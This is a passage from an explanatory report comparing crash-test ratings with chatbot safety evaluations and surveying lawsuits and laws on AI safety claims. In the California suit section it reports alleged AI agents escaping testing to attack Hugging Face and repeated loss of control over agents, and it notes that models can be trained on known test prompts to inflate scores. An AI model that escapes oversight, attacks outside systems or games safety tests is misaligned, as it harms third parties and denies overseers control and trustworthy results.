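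Carmakers responded quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then got a good rating. IIHS researchers wanted to know whether passengers had benefited too, so they took seven small SUVs with good ratings on the driver's side and crashed them on the other side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results:

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
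|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

The crash pushed the RAV4's structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the passenger's door opened. In the Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. With their bumper covers removed, the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but were also much weaker on the passenger's side, probably because their makers had used stronger or thicker material only on the driver's side.

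Improving the driver's side first wasn't cheating. It made drivers safer, and IIHS had encouraged makers to do it if that let them improve more vehicles sooner, since every car has a driver. Three of the seven SUVs had fairly similar structures on both sides, and the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. But someone who bought a RAV4 for its good rating and usually sat in the passenger seat would have been badly misled.

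A second check suggests that the testing shaped the designs. In the moderate overlap test, the RAV4 and the CR-V did about equally well on both sides. Becky Mueller, who led the study, explained that many models are sold worldwide and undergo that test on the other side in countries where people drive on the left. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so carmakers had less reason to strengthen both sides for it.

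IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings in 2017 and made them a requirement for its top award. In the first official round, ten of 13 midsize cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). Because these were midsize cars and not SUVs, the results don't show how much makers had improved in a year. By 2023, nearly every vehicle that IIHS tested was rated good on both sides. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that this had saved 185 lives by 2024, but the number is uncertain, and nobody has published a separate study of the passenger-side test.

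IIHS then found a similar gap in the back seat, which lacked some of the improvements made for people in front. In 2022 it added a dummy the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old behind the driver. Families buy minivans to carry children in the back, but minivans still do poorly in this test four years later.

### Why crash ratings have lasted

Carmakers know exactly how IIHS and Euro NCAP will test their cars, and they design for those tests. This does little harm, because a maker usually has to build a stronger car to score better, and that car also protects people in similar crashes on the road. By contrast, training a chatbot on known test prompts may raise its score without making it much safer.

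Buying cars from dealers also makes it hard for a maker to submit a special version, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Arena. But the ratings are not fully independent of carmakers. To rate more vehicles on the passenger's side, IIHS let makers submit video and data from their own tests and carried out occasional audits (IIHS, 2017). IIHS's *Small overlap front* discloses that the rating of CX-5 models from 2017 to 2025 is based on one such test, run by Mazda.

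IIHS's funders pay for injuries that its ratings fail to predict, so they benefit when researchers find gaps in the tests. IIHS developed the small overlap test from research on people killed or seriously hurt in cars with good ratings.

NHTSA's census of fatal crashes on public roads makes much of this research possible. IIHS also publishes driver death rates for individual models. *Driver death rates remain high among small cars* gives rates for 2017 models, from zero for seven of them to 141 driver deaths per million registered vehicle years for the Ford Fiesta, which was rated marginal in the small overlap crash test. These rates also depend on who drives each model and how, so they can't replace a crash test, but they can show that a car does worse on the road than its rating suggests.

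### Crash tests for chatbots

*We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (Reed, 2026) makes Common Sense Media's case for the comparison with crash tests. Reed expects published results to start a "race to the top on safety", as crash tests did among carmakers, and notes that the institute will evaluate products and leave regulation to governments. He also cites hairdryers, where electrocutions fell from an average of 13 a year to a single death in seven years after Underwriters Laboratories toughened its standard in the early 1990s. Reed says that IIHS's crash ratings go back half a century, but only the government programme is nearly that old.

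The case is strongest on how companies respond to published results. Miko gave parents a way to turn off its robot's chatbot after outsiders published bad results, and FoloToy's bear stopped talking at length about sex. The institute plans to release tests that developers can run themselves. These should help developers find faults early but will make it easier to train a model on the test.

AI products change much more often than cars, but crash testers have had to deal with changes too. IIHS gave its top 2026 award only to Hyundai Palisades built after November 2025, when, it says, Hyundai changed the rear seat belt buckles. Owners can find the build date on a label by the driver's door, but a chatbot's users often can't tell which version they are using. A chatbot fix can reach all users overnight, though, while a 2015 RAV4 with a weak passenger side may stay on the road for 20 years.

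The variety of conversations is harder to allow for. A car that protects its driver at 40 mph will almost certainly do so in the same crash at 35 mph, but a chatbot that answers one question safely may fail when a child rewords it or asks again an hour later. The harm also depends on the child, since an answer that one teenager laughs at could put another in danger. Long and repeated test conversations reduce this problem, but testers can't know which untested conversations matter most without evidence from real use. Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard welcomed the institute as a way to learn how models affect young people, as well as how the models "work in a beaker".

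That evidence is what AI ratings lack most. There is no agreed record of injuries linked to chatbots, companies hold most of the conversations, and the cause of a death may be disputed for years, as in the Raine case. Even with good records, a small effect would be hard to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12% difference in deaths between two equally large groups of users, researchers would need roughly 1,000 deaths in one group and 900 in the other. Detecting a 70% difference would require only about 30 deaths in total. Studies of less severe but more common harms, such as emergency visits after self-harm, could give an answer sooner.

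The institute can publish ratings without waiting for such studies. IIHS had been rating cars for ten years when its 2005 study linked the moderate overlap results to driver deaths. In the meantime, IIHS engineers could use sensors in the dummies to estimate the risk of particular injuries. The institute has no equivalent way to estimate how many missed statements about suicide will lead to an injury or a death.

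## Legal penalties for false safety claims

American consumer law limits what a company can say about a chatbot's safety, though it sets no minimum safety standard. The FTC enforces the federal law against deceptive practices, and each state has a similar law. Two companies have already faced enforcement action over the error or accuracy rate they advertised for an AI product. The much larger suits that states brought against OpenAI in 2026 mostly concern broader promises.

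### Evidence before the advertisement

An advertiser needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC set out this rule in 1972 in a case about Un-Burn, a Pfizer sunburn remedy, and explained it further in a 1984 policy statement. An advertiser that says "tests show" must have the tests. How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on the kind of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

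Suppose a company advertises on Monday that its chatbot blocks 99% of requests for self-harm instructions, but doesn't test this until Tuesday. Even if the result is 99%, the company broke the rule on Monday because it had no basis for the number then.

The rule doesn't apply to vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. No test could show that a chatbot is not "thoughtfully designed", and courts assume that reasonable buyers discount such phrases. But context can turn praise into a factual claim. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became a misleading statement of fact when Papa John's used it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't proved that the comparisons affected what people bought. By the same reasoning, "built for safety" could become a factual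 claim if a company printed it above a chart of test results.

The FTC looks at the overall impression an advertisement gives, so an accurate score can also be deceptive. GPT-4o's perfect score for refusing to give self-harm instructions came from tests using single prompts. If OpenAI had advertised the score to parents as proof that long conversations were safe, its accuracy would have been a poor defence.

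### Pieces Technologies and its hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 (a hallucination is a statement the AI made up). At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying the product with patient data.

The Texas attorney general investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office said the advertised error rates were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, but it didn't publish its own rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that it had represented its rate accurately, so outsiders still don't know how often the product made severe errors.

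A rate this low takes a lot of evidence to support. If a tester finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Pieces would therefore have needed about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe hallucination. A hospital that produced 500 summaries a day would need 600 days to reach that number, and somebody qualified would have to check each one against the patient's record. If the true rate were ten times the advertised limit, a hospital that checked 1,000 summaries would still have a 90% chance of finding no severe hallucinations.

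The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". Under the settlement, Pieces must either explain what any advertised measure means and how it calculated the result, or hire an independent auditor and keep its claims consistent with the auditor's findings. Pieces paid no penalty. The settlement deals well with undefined scores, but Pieces can also comply by not advertising any numbers.

### Workado and the 98% detector

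Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised the tool as about 98% accurate and said it had developed it using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%.

Suppose a teacher checks 100 essays, 20 of them written by AI, with a detector that is equally accurate on AI and human writing. At 98% accuracy, the detector would flag about 20 AI essays and wrongly flag one or two human-written ones, while at 53% it would flag 11 AI essays and wrongly flag 38 human-written ones.

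Like many safety claims, Workado's relied on a high score on one kind of material, which was weak evidence of how well the product would work on the material customers had. The FTC needed to show only that Workado lacked evidence for the claim customers would take from the number, not that the company had invented it.

The FTC's August 2025 final order requires Workado to have reliable evidence before making accuracy claims, to keep that evidence, and to email customers about the case. Workado paid nothing, since the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Breaking the order could cost it up to $53,088 per violation.

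An earlier FTC case involved a claim closer to one about safety. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no adequate evidence for advertising its facial recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". That is a numerical claim too, and zero is especially hard to support. IntelliVision also settled without a fine.

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. As News From The States noted, the *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which includes the phrase "Built with safety in mind". The state wrote "Not so" in response to that phrase.

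Florida lists five kinds of deception. It alleges that OpenAI:

- falsely assured the public that ChatGPT is safe, partly by calling safety a core part of its mission
- falsely claimed that ChatGPT can carry out complex tasks
- gave ChatGPT a false appearance of human characteristics
- falsely claimed that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing
- failed to warn people of its dangers.

None of these is a safety score. The complaint quotes one test result from OpenAI's marketing, that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on data science tasks, but that is a claim about capability. The Raine family's lawyers, by contrast, based part of their case on two published safety scores. Developers rarely put safety scores in launch announcements, which may be why a state looking for deceptive advertising found mostly slogans.

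Florida's most specific allegation is about testing. The state says OpenAI moved up GPT-4o's launch to get ahead of Google and replaced months of safety testing with one week. It quotes an employee as saying that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. If a court accepts this account, it will still have to decide what "adequate" testing would have been. It would most likely look to industry practice and OpenAI's own written procedures. Florida relies on those procedures when it says the company's safety framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems.

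Florida also cites outside studies, but some of them are weak evidence about ChatGPT. In one, a depressed teenager planned to stay in her bedroom for a month, and chatbots supported the plan 90% of the time. That figure combines several chatbots, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT supported the plan. Even a precise failure rate for ChatGPT wouldn't prove deception unless OpenAI had told people something that conflicted with it.

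Florida's law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a company acts wilfully if it should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The total would depend heavily on how a court counted violations. The maximum would be $100,000 if the court counted ten misleading statements as ten violations, but $500 million if it counted one violation for each of 50,000 users who saw them. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state also wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

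### The suits of October and November

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix, so they don't represent eight independent investigations. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. They describe a façade of safety that included OpenAI's non-profit status, a pledge of computing power for safety research, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app.

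States suing OpenAI say it misled people into believing that ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing (Fortune, 2026, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*). Iowa's petition focuses on missing warnings and restrictions, especially for minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*).

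California sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The case is mainly about what happens before a product goes on sale. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state calls those statements misleading because the agents escaped and because OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

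Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The state alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

The statements in dispute vary a good deal in how easily anyone could check them:

| Statement or promise | States that object | Evidence that could settle it |
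|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Florida | Almost none, unless the context makes it a specific claim |
| ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing | Florida and the eight October states | Test records, once a court decides what "adequate" means |
| OpenAI monitors experimental models and tests them securely | California | Logs, internal policies and records of escapes |
| OpenAI would give safety research 20% of its computing power | Florida and the October states | Records of how it used its computers |

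The last of these is closest to the Pieces and Workado cases because it contains a number. In July 2023, OpenAI promised the safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, spread over four years. Florida alleges that the team received only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, mostly on its oldest and worst chips. These percentages may be shares of different totals. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold after the promise, the full promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI dissolved the team in less than a year, so growth probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but a court would need the actual amounts and evidence that the pledge influenced consumers.

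### OpenAI's response and the state of the cases

All of these are allegations, and none of the state cases has gone to trial. OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). "Industry-leading" is probably puffery, but OpenAI also said that many other AI products lack these protections, a claim that anyone could check by comparing products.

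*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is meant for users aged 13 and older, and that those under 18 need a parent's permission. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average reveals little about the teenagers at most risk. If 99 teenagers use ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one uses it for eight hours, the average is still under 15 minutes.

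Fortune points out that the allegations in the October suits may all predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. A better product wouldn't make earlier claims true, though it could affect what a court orders OpenAI to change. In October Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended, and urged OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe version.

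OpenAI said in October that it was reviewing "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July attack. California says the company has since admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Both statements could be true if most of those incidents were minor.

The courts may never decide which safety statements were deceptive. In August Meta settled similar claims from nearly every state for $18 billion and agreed to stronger protections for children, and OpenAI could also settle. Florida and California also accuse OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. A state can win that claim without proving that an advertisement was false.

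### What the new laws add

Consumer protection law mostly applies after a company has chosen to say something. Several newer laws make AI companies say more.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess and manage serious risks. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. Outsiders can compare a published framework with the company's conduct. For example, if a company writes "we test every model for biological risks before release", its own records can prove the claim false.

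California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks. It bans these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so a false claim about how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager would fall under ordinary consumer law.

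California's SB 1119, on children's chatbots, is closer to what worries parents. Such a law improves advertising more when it defines a company's duties precisely. For example, if a law requires a company to test long conversations, a regulator can check the company's claim that it complies.

Illinois' SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Until then, buyers will have to rely on the companies' unaudited statements. An auditor could catch a company that falsely claims to follow its safety framework, but is less likely to notice that the framework is weak if the audit checks only compliance.

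Federal commitments are voluntary. Under an accord signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors must check. Because they choose their own auditors, they could also shop for favorable ones, which random assignment prevented in Gujarat.

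A voluntary promise can have legal force once a company advertises it. No law required TRUSTe to review its members every year, but the FTC acted against TRUSTe for claiming to do so while skipping reviews. An AI company could face similar action if it tells customers that an outside auditor has checked its safety controls when the auditor has not.

### Better claims or fewer claims

The threat of a penalty gives companies a reason to test before they advertise, but also a reason to replace numbers with slogans. Suppose a precise safety score would bring a company $2 million in extra profit before testing costs and penalties, and a vague slogan would bring $1.5 million with no risk of a penalty. Proper testing costs $0.8 million. A false score carries a $10 million penalty, and the company's chance of having to pay it is 10% without testing and 1% with it. Testing then raises the expected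 profit from advertising a score from $1 million to $1.1 million, but the company would still make more from the slogan.

| What the company advertises | Gain with no penalty | Expected gain with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A score without proper testing | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
| A score after proper testing | $1.2 million | $1.1 million |
| A vague slogan | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

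The untested score is the most profitable choice when there is no penalty. A penalty makes testing more profitable than publishing an untested score, but the slogan is then the most profitable of the three. If buyers were more sceptical and the slogan brought in only $0.5 million, the company would earn most by testing its product and publishing the result. Liability therefore works better when buyers ignore slogans, or when courts treat some slogans as factual claims, as Florida is asking a court to do.

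Complaints against OpenAI have also cited the company's honest findings about its models. Florida's attorney general quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes, to argue that the company knew of the danger. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's later admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". But a company that withheld such a finding could face a worse accusation if the finding came out in court, because Florida also treats failure to warn as deceptive.

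Research on investor lawsuits offers some evidence for the fear that legal penalties make companies disclose less. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies sued by shareholders over their disclosures generally gave investors less information afterwards. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that more high-technology companies published forecasts after a 1995 law protected certain forecasts from lawsuits. However, *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (Skinner, 1994) argued that the risk of being sued can lead companies to announce bad news early, because shareholders have less to complain about if they hear it promptly. These studies concern financial forecasts, and investors soon find out whether a forecast was right, which is not the case with safety tests.

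OpenAI kept publishing mental health scores after the Raine family sued, including some that had fallen from one model to the next. Outsiders can't tell whether it also dropped tests or left out results on its lawyers' advice. It seems to have been less open with investigators. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. That is one side's account of a legal dispute, and companies often resist broad subpoenas for ordinary reasons such as cost and confidentiality.

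No study seems to have compared AI companies' safety claims before and after these cases. A researcher could collect product pages and system cards from before and after the Workado order and count how many gave numbers, and how many of those also described the test. If fewer gave numbers but a larger share of those described the test, liability would be both discouraging numerical claims and improving the ones companies still made.
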